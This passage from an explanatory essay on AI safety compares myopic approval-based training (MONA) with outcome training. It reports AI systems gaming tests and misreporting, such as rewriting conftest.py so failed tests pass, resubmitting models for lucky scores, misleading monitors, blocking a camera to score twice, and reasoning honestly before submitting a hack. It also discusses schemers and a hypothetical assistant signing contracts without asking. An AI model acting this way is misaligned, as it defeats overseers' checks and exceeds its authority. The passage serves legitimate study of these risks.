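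The coding task from the MONA paper is different, because the system writes the tests that will later measure its program. Suppose developers label each set of ten tests by sampling eight programs and recording the average share of tests they pass. Varied tests catch many mistakes, so the average might be 0.6. If all ten tests use the same empty list as input, it might be 0.95. Training each step only on its own label would then teach the system to write trivial tests. This would happen even if none of the eight programs exploits the tests, because genuine but imperfect attempts also pass easy tests more often.

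Developers commonly use such labels to train a reward model, which then rates new steps without running any completions. Like the price in a prediction market, its rating is set before the result of the new step is known and predicts measured success. A reward model trained on the labels in this example would prefer trivial tests even if it had never seen any of the programs that followed them. Calling the training "process supervision" because every step has a rating obscures the important difference between a high rating that means the step looked sensible to someone and one that means steps like it led to high scores.

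### The case for hindsight

Some hacks are easier to catch once their consequences are visible. Suppose the manager asks the canteen assistant whether a caterer can cook for people with nut allergies. The assistant hasn't found out but says yes. The manager likes the clear answer and rates it 0.9, but would have given only 0.6 to "I don't know". A week later, after an employee with an allergy has gone without lunch, the manager would rate the false answer 0.1. Training on the immediate rating teaches the assistant to make things up. Shortening the horizon doesn't help, because the false answer is rewarded within a single step.

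In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing this kind of flattery with hindsight feedback, which shows overseers the simulated outcome of an AI system's action before they rate it. This addresses an acknowledged weakness of MONA. An overseer who knows what followed from an answer has more relevant information than one who has to guess, and when the answer makes a false claim about allergies, that information helps the overseer rate it correctly.

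Hindsight misleads the overseer about the vague questionnaire. An overseer who looks back on a month with a canteen score of 0.9 will tend to approve of the questionnaire that produced it. The questionnaire determines what the overseer learns about the food, whereas the false claim about allergies doesn't hide the missed lunches. Hindsight fails when the evidence passes through something the system controls, so it would work here too if the overseer were shown the actual meals.

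Simulated outcomes have an advantage over real ones because the overseer can judge them before the system has a chance to alter the overseer's state of mind. In his conversation with Filan, Lindner returned to the example of a chemical that makes the overseer woozy and generous with approval. An overseer who watches a simulation in which they take the chemical and then approve of it has reason to be suspicious, while one who has already taken it may just approve. Filan replied that the overseer could be just as suspicious of an unusual business plan that the simulator correctly predicts will do well, and the system would then learn to propose less profitable plans.

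Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight is safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, and that other methods should deal with single-step hacks. The main candidate is *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. This division of labour is plausible, but they also say that all the proposals for scalable oversight so far work only within limits, which may be unavoidable. Their experiment with the frozen model is evidence against one automatic form of hindsight, but they did not compare human overseers who see simulated outcomes with those who don't.

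The case for using hindsight is therefore good when the consequences soon become plain and the system has no later steps to prepare for, as when a chatbot answers one question. The case weakens as tasks get longer, because the system has more chances to shape the evidence that the overseer will eventually see.

### A learned overseer that never meets a hack

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath tested learned overseers trained on 512 and 2,048 examples, with horizons of one and four steps and training runs of 768, 1,536 and 3,072 steps. Strong hacking didn't return under any of them. The best run produced no hacking but also little intended behaviour, 11.9% compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

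At least three explanations fit this result. The approval may have discouraged hacking, as it is meant to in MONA. Training may have been too short for the system to learn much. Or the overseer's two simple classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, however long training lasted. Heath raises all three possibilities himself. We would expect no hacking under any of them, so the result gives little reason to prefer one to another.

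The numbers suggest a system that had barely begun to learn. If the reported training steps are moves on the grid, as is usual, then 1,536 of them fill about 31 episodes of the maximum length, while the million steps of the original experiments fill 20,000. Heath gives the best run's true return as −0.363. An episode that runs for all 50 moves without a box in the hole costs 0.5. Suppose the system failed like this in 88.1% of episodes and took 35 moves in the rest, earning 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 each time. The average would be

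0.881 × (−0.5) + 0.119 × 0.65 ≈ −0.363

Other combinations could give the same figure, but 35 moves is a lot on a board with 16 squares, and a system that needs that many is probably moving aimlessly and sometimes pushing a box in by luck.

None of the successful episodes involved hacking, but that doesn't help settle the question either, because blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more moves than pushing in one box. A system that succeeds by luck will nearly always succeed in the shorter way, whatever the overseer rewards.

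Most of the configurations also had only one random seed. One of the three full-length trials of ordinary PPO didn't learn to hack either, so a single run without hacking is weak evidence even when training is long enough.

Short experiments could separate some of the explanations. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 1,536 steps would show whether a system can discover the hack in that time. If it can't, the absence of hacking under the learned overseer isn't evidence that the overseer prevents it. Perfect approval with the same 1,536 steps would show whether the classifiers or the short training caused the failures. Heath's software supports both settings, but his main comparison relies on DeepMind's long runs. He also changed the neural network, ran four copies of the environment at once and rescaled the rewards, so a fair comparison needs new runs with the same setup. Testing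 whether the learned overseer is safe once the system is competent would take much longer training, with many random seeds.

Even a good result would leave open whether MONA works against hacks that nobody has recognised, which are the ones it is meant for. To train this overseer's two classifiers, someone had to distinguish intended behaviour from hacking. A closer test would train the overseer only on examples labelled with the measured reward, which is highest when the agent blocks the camera and scores twice.

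## How strong developers' selection is compared with direct outcome training

Even if an overseer's approval never depends on results, the company that employs the overseer may still choose its training design by results. Defenders of process supervision can accept this but argue that the selection is weak. A company tries few designs, because each one takes a whole training run, and people can read a design before anyone uses it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also finds multi-step hacks by crediting individual actions for what they led to, and the company's choice of design gives no such credit.

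Ought thought that small amounts of outcome optimization would be acceptable. In its example, a search engine judges web pages by a process that people understand and uses visitors' ratings only to set a few numbers, such as the weight of each consideration. But Ought also lists the automatic search for better network architectures as outcome supervision, so it didn't consider selection harmless just because it happens outside the training run.

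### Counting bits

One way to compare selection with training is to count how much information about results can reach the finished system. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of N designs from a list conveys at most log₂ N bits, so for 100 designs the limit is

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

A training run of 100,000 episodes, each ending in a pass or a fail, can convey up to 100,000 bits, about 15,000 times as much.

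The figure for training is generous, because a pass/fail reward conveys a full bit only if both results are equally likely. If the system passes 1% of the time, each reward conveys about 0.08 bits on average, and the whole run conveys about 8,000, which is still over a thousand times as many as 6.6. The blog post *Bits per sample* makes this kind of calculation for language models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before they receive a reward.

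The figure for selection is too low because it is calculated for 100 designs fixed in advance, whereas developers usually look at one result before deciding what to try next. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, study a search in which the developer learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. With 50 attempts, the first seven improvements can fall in about 14 million patterns. Identifying one of these patterns takes almost 24 bits, compared with 5.6 for picking one of 50 models from a fixed list. Developers who see the actual scores can learn more.

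Selection also continues across generations of systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive. Choosing the best of 100 systems in each of ten generations would add up to 66 bits of selection, which is still very little.

A small number of bits of selection protects against hacks that need many coincidences, such as a 20-step scheme that relies on 20 independent mistakes by the overseer. If a design has an even chance of causing each mistake, about one design in a million produces the whole hack, and a company that tries 100 designs has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. But if one instruction causes all 20 mistakes, the company can select the hack by choosing between two sets of instructions.

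A small number of bits can still change behaviour a lot. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning keeps improving language models even though, by this kind of count, it should be extremely inefficient. A developer's choice can have an even larger effect per bit. Choosing a long optimization horizon over a short one takes a single bit, and ordinary training then supplies thousands more.

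### The best of a hundred designs

Selection by a flawed measure also leaves developers with less than they think they have. Suppose a design's measured score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measured score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best of 100 designs scores about

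2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.5

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The company believes its design is worth 3.5 when it is worth about 1.8. That is still much better than a design picked at random, which is worth 0 on average. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score about 5.6, of which a fifth, or 1.1, would be quality. Under these assumptions, trying more designs always improves the expected quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

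Unlike a small random error, a hack can add a great deal to the score of a system that does something terrible. Suppose one design in 1,000 leads to such a system. The last column of the table gives the chance that a company tries at least one such design, and the two columns before it describe a search that includes none.

| Designs tried | Bits, at most | Average score of the best | True quality of the best | Chance of a disastrous design |
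|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of designs from 10 to 1,000 triples the number of bits, but raises the chance that at least one design is disastrous from 1% to 63%. The limit on bits restricts how finely a company can choose among its candidates, but not how bad they can be. If a disastrous design is on the list and scores highest, the company will pick it. The canteen company needed only 2 bits to pick the full hack out of four designs.

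The danger therefore depends on whether high scorers are more likely to be bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, describe this with the function

η(s) = P(M = 1 | S = s)

Here S is a candidate's score, and M = 1 means that the candidate is misaligned, or behaves in ways its developers don't want. If η rises with the score, picking high scorers makes misalignment more common. If η is flat, it makes no difference. Their candidates were answers for a language model to train on, which are much smaller than training designs. In a test with reward hacking, η varied by less than 10 percentage points, so selection should have had little effect. The model's alignment still changed a good deal, and training without any selection suppressed the hacking about as well as the best alternative. They suggest that the prompts and the style of the answers mattered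 more than which answers they picked.

A canteen score that rewards vague questionnaires would give a rising η, though the company couldn't see this from the scores alone.

### Discarding a system or adjusting it

The defenders' best point is that comparing finished systems doesn't credit individual actions for the results. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but add that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters, generally needs less data than evolution.

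Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that the difference is one of kind. In his example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI system, and one idea in ten works. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, although a tiny adjustment would let any misaligned system pass. If the developers train a system to pass the test, training will probably make the tiny adjustment, and the chance that the system is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead test only finished systems and discard those that fail, the chance that a system which passes is aligned becomes

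(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The test remains useful because nothing has adjusted the misaligned systems to pass it. Since 18% of systems pass, the developers need five or six training runs on average to get one that passes.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence works well, unless a poster round the corner shows the sentence and the prize, because then people who don't speak French will look up the translation first.

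By the same arithmetic, selection can favour hacks. Suppose one design in ten leads to a hacking system, and 90% of hacking systems but only 10% of honest ones reach the company's target score. If the company keeps retraining until a system reaches the target, selection alone raises the risk of ending up with a hacking system from 10% to 50%. Direct training on the score could well do worse, because it can also turn honest systems into hacking ones.

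MacDermott accepts that real developers do more than retrain at random. They use earlier scores to choose their next idea and usually want the highest score they can get, and both habits bring selection closer to training. He also accepts that a weak test helps little. If 1% of systems are aligned and aligned systems pass the test just twice as often as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter pointed out that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case retraining would hardly help.

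Reading a design protects a company only if the problem is visible in it. A manager who reads an instruction to praise vague questionnaires may ask what it is for. But all the instructions in the canteen example sounded reasonable, and the hack arose from a combination of two of them. Developers also choose between things that nobody can interpret, such as random seeds. If two training runs follow the same instructions and differ only in their seeds, nobody can tell from the design which system will hack. Krueger's experiment, in which an outer loop brought back far-sighted behaviour, involved no written instructions.

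### What repeated testing has done to benchmarks

For decades, machine learning researchers have tried many methods on the same public test data and built on whichever scored best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that reusing test data invalidates the statistical guarantees, because a method may overfit, scoring best by fitting chance features of that data.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for overfitting to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled pictures, by making new test sets that followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Newer models lost less than older ones, and each percentage point gained on the old test sets went with a gain of more than one point on the new. If researchers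 had merely adapted their models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most.

Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their progress on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking used separate data. The study compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

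In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) attribute the small effect to the similarity of the models people submit, which makes testing many of them rather like testing a few. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) also suggest that analysts may use the test data only to see whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best, and so learn little about chance patterns in that data.

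The results are less reassuring when software does the searching. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed automatic searches for good training settings. About 60% of the searches showed no harm from repeated testing. The harm was mild in most of the others, but some ended with settings worse than the defaults.

Bertran and colleagues had AI agents search for better models on eight tasks. A second agent then had to reproduce the results from the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens. By the researchers' criterion, it matched or beat the original at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had improved its score. A description that short can't contain much about the random quirks of the test data.

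They then gave agents the test examples and told them to maximize the score above all else. At 38 of 102 points, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on data the agents had never seen. Most ordinary research is far less extreme, which helps explain why its benchmarks have held up.

These studies are good evidence against the worry that selection mostly rewards luck. They are much weaker evidence about hacks, because they test whether a gain survives on new data of the same kind. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a system can hack its reward even if it generalises perfectly. For example, the vague questionnaire that earns 0.9 this month will also earn 0.9 next month with a different group of staff.

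Selection can do more damage when the score is a matter of taste and developers can hide their failed attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes on their answers. A few companies could test several versions in private and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error, the best score will on average be too high by about two standard deviations of that error, even though choosing one version out of 27 conveys fewer than 5 bits of information.

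Singh and colleagues also estimate that training on data from the Arena can improve performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test with questions of the same type. That gain comes from training, so it shouldn't count as evidence about selection.

### When AI systems run the search

The defenders' reply assumes that people try the designs and that trying them is slow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (also published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*), Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the search instead. The agents had to invent training methods to counter ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery.

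For each kind, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, trained a small language model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result for the other agents to build on. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

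Picking the best of the roughly 150 methods tried against one kind of behaviour conveys 7.2 bits, only slightly more than the 6.6 bits from picking the best of 100. But the agents based each proposal on earlier scores, so the winning method reflects more information than this count includes. Trying more methods also raises the chance that one of them contains a hack.

People also read less of each design. Chen and colleagues required the agents to describe every method in a short paper before seeing its results. One AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or imitated a stronger model, and another compared the code with the paper. The monitors may have read the 1,601 methods more thoroughly than a busy person would. But this works only if they recognise what is wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry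 that convincing research will contain errors that both humans and agents miss, especially on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer.

On the tasks Chen and colleagues chose, the search worked well. The top-scoring method against each kind of behaviour also reduced it on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, as Chen and colleagues note.

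Scoring the agents on the geometric mean of their progress across all the benchmarks probably helped. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0, so it can't score well by exploiting only some of the benchmarks. When the agents improved their methods against a single benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Submitting a model ten times raises its best score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the random error on average, without improving the model. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor, and some used more than one method. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three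 for its task. But the count includes only the cheating that another AI system detected, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

Using several agents may add its own risk, since Anthropic found in separate work that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Tests held in reserve

A company can reduce these risks by keeping some tests out of the search. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Because the benchmark had influenced that choice, they did their final check with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

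A reserved test is no longer an independent check if developers use it for selection. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Petri scores guided the search, so the 65% isn't an independent check.

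Repeating an audit until a system passes has a similar effect. If a misaligned system has a 10% chance of passing and a company tests 20 of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats alignment tests as a selection pressure of this kind, which can favour models that only appear aligned.

Limiting the number of trials is therefore a safeguard, and it may sacrifice little quality. In the table above, a company that tries 100 designs instead of 1,000 loses about 0.5 in true quality and lowers the chance of a disastrous design from 63% to 10%. The limit has to cover private and abandoned attempts, or the company could report only the winning design, as Singh and colleagues describe.

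Developers can also reveal less about each result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to query the same test data repeatedly without overfitting. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether a model had beaten the previous best, and these agents did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores. With 5,000 test examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of accuracy on new data from the same source. The guarantee covers luck in the choice of examples, but if the examples reward a hack, the hack will score just as well on the new data.

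For that, developers need tests with different flaws. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers should train on some measures of alignment and reserve others, because the ones they leave out of training determine how well they can still measure alignment. MacDermott suggests that several decent tests could together be as good as one excellent test. In his example, a system that passes two independent tests, each with his original error rates, has a 90% chance of being aligned:

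(0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.9

The developers would need about 11 training runs on average to find such a system. If both tests miss the same misaligned systems, the second test leaves the chance at 50%.

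## Whether training on forecasts teaches a system to pursue outcomes

Independent tests show how a system behaves, but two systems can behave alike for different reasons. One canteen assistant might write demanding questionnaires because it expects the overseer to rate them highly, and another because it expects them to lead to better lunches. Here, a system *wants* a result if it chooses its actions to bring that result about. Training rewards the questionnaire whatever the reason for writing it, so a system trained only on approval could still learn to want outcomes.

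AI safety researchers often distinguish *outer misalignment* from *inner misalignment*. As Filan explained on AXRP, outer misalignment is bad behaviour that training rewarded. In inner misalignment, the system has a bad goal but hides it by behaving well, so training neither rewards the bad behaviour nor removes the goal. Lindner agreed that MONA is mostly about outer misalignment.

The argument in the MONA paper supports only the claim that training does not adjust the system according to what it achieves later. A system trained this way could still pursue later results. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes claim more, as when they write that a MONA system that knows how to carry out a hack will not "choose" to, because it does not "care" about rewards for later actions.

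### One behaviour, several motives

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an essay on predicting what AI systems will want, treats training as selecting among *cognitive patterns*, the ways of thinking inside a model that determine its actions. A pattern survives if the actions it produces lead training to keep it. Three kinds of pattern could survive equally well.

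A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. In the canteen example, this would be an assistant that wants high ratings. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and seeks high ratings because they keep it in use. A *kludge* has several narrower aims that happened to earn good ratings, such as a liking for long questionnaires and polite emails.

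All three write the same questionnaire during training. Suppose the company then gives the assistant control of the software that stores its ratings. The fitness-seeker has a reason to change the ratings, and the schemer has a reason to use its new access for its own goal. The kludge probably keeps writing long questionnaires, since none of its aims concern the software.

The essay warns that the model leaves out a system's own reflection, which might be the main cause of what the system wants. Motives may also change while a system is in use, especially if AI systems gain better memory and influence each other much as people do through culture. Knowing exactly what training selects for would therefore not be enough to predict a system's goals.

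### A preference that passes every audit

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes explains how a system trained on audits could come to pursue real consequences. To predict how an auditor will rate a proposal, the system has to predict what the auditor expects to happen. Those expectations are usually related to what would happen, so the system's own forecasts help it predict the rating. Good forecasts and good ratings then tend to occur together, and Byrnes expects the system to end up valuing some of the forecast consequences for their own sake. Training reinforces this preference because it helps the system in the next audit.

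An obvious objection is that training will correct a system that ever gives up a good rating now for something it wants later. Byrnes accepts this, but the correction only works where the rating and the preference disagree. Suppose the canteen assistant picks the option with the highest value of

predicted rating + w × predicted savings

Savings are in units of $100,000, and w is the weight the assistant has come to give them. The numbers are invented, and a real network might not contain any such formula.

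| Situation | Option | Predicted rating | Predicted savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ask one caterer for an offer | 0.4 | $5,000 |
| Training | Ask five caterers for offers | 0.7 | $20,000 |
| Training | Recommend the good caterer | 0.6 | $0 |
| Training | Recommend the cheapest caterer | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| After training | Ask five caterers for offers | 0.7 | $20,000 |
| After training | Sign long contracts for the whole company without asking | 0.1 | $1,000,000 |

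Asking five caterers is the better choice for any non-negative w, so training on that task doesn't change w. When choosing a caterer, though, an assistant with w above 1 recommends the cheapest one and gets the lower rating, so training lowers w. Once w has fallen to, say, 0.5, the assistant always picks the option the overseer prefers, and training stops lowering w.

The company then puts the assistant in charge of all its purchasing. Asking for five offers is now worth 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 to the assistant, and signing the contracts is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.1, so it signs. The overseer can give this a terrible rating afterwards, but the contracts already bind the company. Byrnes worries that a sufficiently capable system could succeed at something far outside its training on the first try, in which case the correction would come too late.

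More training tasks in which savings conflict with approval would lower w. A weight of 0.05 would stop the assistant from signing to save $1 million, but not to save $2 million. To prevent such choices no matter how large the savings, training would have to remove the preference completely.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a system that uses something to make predictions will come to value it. A weather forecaster can use air pressure without caring about it. Byrnes takes this step because he expects that if several ways of valuing situations explain past rewards equally well, a future system will tend to keep the one it finds first. An assistant that notices early that savings are linked to ratings might therefore keep valuing savings even after it has learned to predict the overseer more exactly. This is a reasonable conjecture, but he has no experiment to support it.

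### Planning inside a single step

Byrnes's first reaction to process-based supervision was that the name was almost a trick. Each step the system proposes gets a rating, but nobody directly rates the thinking behind the proposal, so within a step, training still rewards a result.

If the assistant has a series of thoughts before it proposes an action, training credits all of them with the reward for that action, because MONA blocks credit only between steps, not within them. If the assistant drafts 20 questionnaires, imagines how the overseer would react to each and submits the most promising, training reinforces the whole search.

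Byrnes says this teaches a system to break a problem into smaller goals and plan ahead, because a productive line of thought leads to a better proposal. He says the system also learns to invent strategies, which can be unlike anything a person would think of as long as the final proposal makes sense to the auditor. It learns to predict the audit in detail and to notice what it is confused about. A system with these abilities has most of what it needs to make its next proposal the first step of a harmful plan, if it has a long-term goal that such a plan would serve.

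During training, the system plans only within its isolated thinking time. Byrnes doubts that this would keep it from planning for the outside world. He offers an analogy, though he isn't sure it is helpful. If people live in a computer simulation, nobody has ever been directly rewarded for affecting the world outside it, yet a few people think about how to do so.

The danger depends on how much thinking fits into a step. Byrnes worries much more about an hour of thinking with a large scratchpad than about a single pass through GPT-4, and more about GPT-4's single pass than GPT-2's, though he can't say where on this scale the danger begins. He wouldn't be concerned about hidden plans if each step allowed very little thinking, but he doubts the system could then do much useful work. Developers choosing the size of a step therefore have reason to consider the thinking behind it as well as its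 effects.

### A search with its own horizon

Ngo's 2020 essay distinguishes myopic (short-sighted) training from myopic thinking. Suppose an overseer rates every action by the best return it can lead to. The system still has to work out which action will be rated highest, and planning far ahead is a good way to do that. The same kinds of thinking therefore earn high scores in both myopic and ordinary training. The defenders of myopic training who replied to Ngo agreed that it needn't produce a myopic thinker.

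Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo on the risk of learned optimization, in which a trained network may search among plans while it runs. That search can extend beyond the time span used in training. They give language models as an example of short-range training producing long-range behaviour, since these models learn by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, yet can write coherent paragraphs.

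Ngo doubts that a system which learned about its myopic training would adopt a short horizon in response. When people learned about evolution, some began to justify behaviour by its contribution to reproductive success, but most people's goals hardly changed. He expects an AI system to have settled most of its goals by the time it understands how developers train it, though he calls this line of thought very speculative.

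A system may also have goals from before its approval training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. For example, a company might start with a model that another developer has trained to be persistent and to make projects succeed. That model could write a vague questionnaire on its first day to make the canteen project look successful.

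MONA can sometimes correct this, as it did in Camera Dropbox when a system started with a habit of blocking the camera. But that system blocked the camera in every episode, so training had many chances to replace the habit. If a model used its hack only after training, training would have no chance to correct it.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky agrees that a system trained on approval could pick up a dangerous goal. In a passage Byrnes quotes, he calls this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from training that reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that it never becomes a serious problem, even if researchers don't learn to shape a system's motives by working directly on its internals.

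The behavioural selection model offers some support for this comparison. When developers train the canteen assistant on its score, wanting a high score gives the assistant an advantage if it achieves one. When they train it on approval, the overseer rates each step before its results occur, so achieving those results gives the assistant no advantage. A preference for real results can survive only by leading the assistant to pick steps that the overseer also likes. In Byrnes's story, wanting savings helps the assistant only to the extent that the overseer agrees with it about what will save money.

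Karnofsky also suggested that approval might leave fewer obvious substitutes for the goal developers intend. A system trained on a canteen score may come to care about the survey answers behind it, which are easy to notice and tamper with. Such substitutes might do less harm under approval. Byrnes finds this possible, but says he would describe it as the claim that outcome-based supervision is even worse.

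Byrnes wants a technical plan that gives a strong reason to believe the system won't want to kill him, and he doesn't think being less dangerous than the alternative is enough. He mentions one approach that is closer to a plan, which is to set traps for a scheming system and penalise it when it falls for them. Developers would then have to make sure it learned to dislike scheming rather than to dislike getting caught. He is more hopeful about intervening directly on a system's motives, but does not think process-based supervision makes this easier.

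The two claims are compatible. If a company will train a powerful system anyway and must choose between these two methods, Karnofsky's comparison is a good reason to prefer approval. But it would not show whether the resulting system is safe enough to use.

### Different expectations about future AI

When Byrnes compares future AI to a human brain, he means AI that uses *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning*. In such a system, the actor chooses actions, the critic learns how good situations are, and the system plans with a learned model of the world. He also assumes that the system thinks at length between proposals and is capable enough to transform the economy.

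Karnofsky's optimism fits a different kind of system, a hypothetical model that learns almost entirely by imitating human text, which he discussed with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. Byrnes describes the training as 99.999…% imitation and the rest reinforcement learning. Byrnes mostly agrees that such a model would make only the kinds of plans people typically make, which don't include a coup against humanity. But he doesn't believe this training could produce an AI that transforms the economy.

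The case for optimism is also weaker if a model thinks at length and nobody rates the thinking itself. If developers reward a model for whatever thinking leads to the best proposal, it may drift from the human ways of planning it first learned by imitation. Farquhar and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train systems based on language models with reinforcement learning over several steps. Such systems still begin by imitating human text, but the more reinforcement learning they receive, the less they resemble Karnofsky's hypothetical model.

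### What models learn from cheating on code

Related experiments test whether rewarding a hack on one task changes what a model does elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the company's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They gave the models programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole involved conftest.py, a test configuration file that a model can use to make failed tests count as passed.

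In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most of the training settings. In the other version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, and left those descriptions out of the instructions. Both Olmo models then learned to use the loopholes, but the GPT-OSS models didn't.

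Golechha and colleagues gave the models six tests for wider misbehaviour. These are the rates for the four runs that learned to hack from the documents alone:

| Run | Average over all tests | Frame Colleague test | Monitor Disruption test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

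Most of the misbehaviour in the first run comes from a single test. Without Frame Colleague, its average would be about 2.4%.

The researchers compared these models with others trained the same way but with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its counterpart. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain because its counterpart also became somewhat worse during training. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the hints, three models misbehaved more, but the largest, GPT-OSS 120B, misbehaved less. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models consistently learned to hack, but that the wider misalignment was inconsistent.

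These results give Karnofsky's comparison some support. If rewarding hacks sometimes makes a model worse in general, a method that rewards fewer hacks should sometimes prevent this. But MONA might not have helped with these loopholes. If a model submits its program and the altered test file together, the hack fits within a single step, and an overseer would have to notice it.

The documents also increased misbehaviour in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their model. Training on documents about hacks can apparently change a model's conduct without any reward for hacking. This fits the warning about a model's character, because approval training would start from a model that had already changed.

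Why a model hacks may affect what else it learns. Some researchers have tried *inoculation prompting*, in which they tell the model to hack during training, hoping it will treat hacking as obedience and not become worse in other ways. In the reproduction, an instruction to hack led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's findings. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

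Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal its motive either. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With a stronger penalty, the model more often reasoned towards an honest solution and then submitted a hack. An overseer who rated that reasoning would have approved it, even though it had little to do with what the model then did.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

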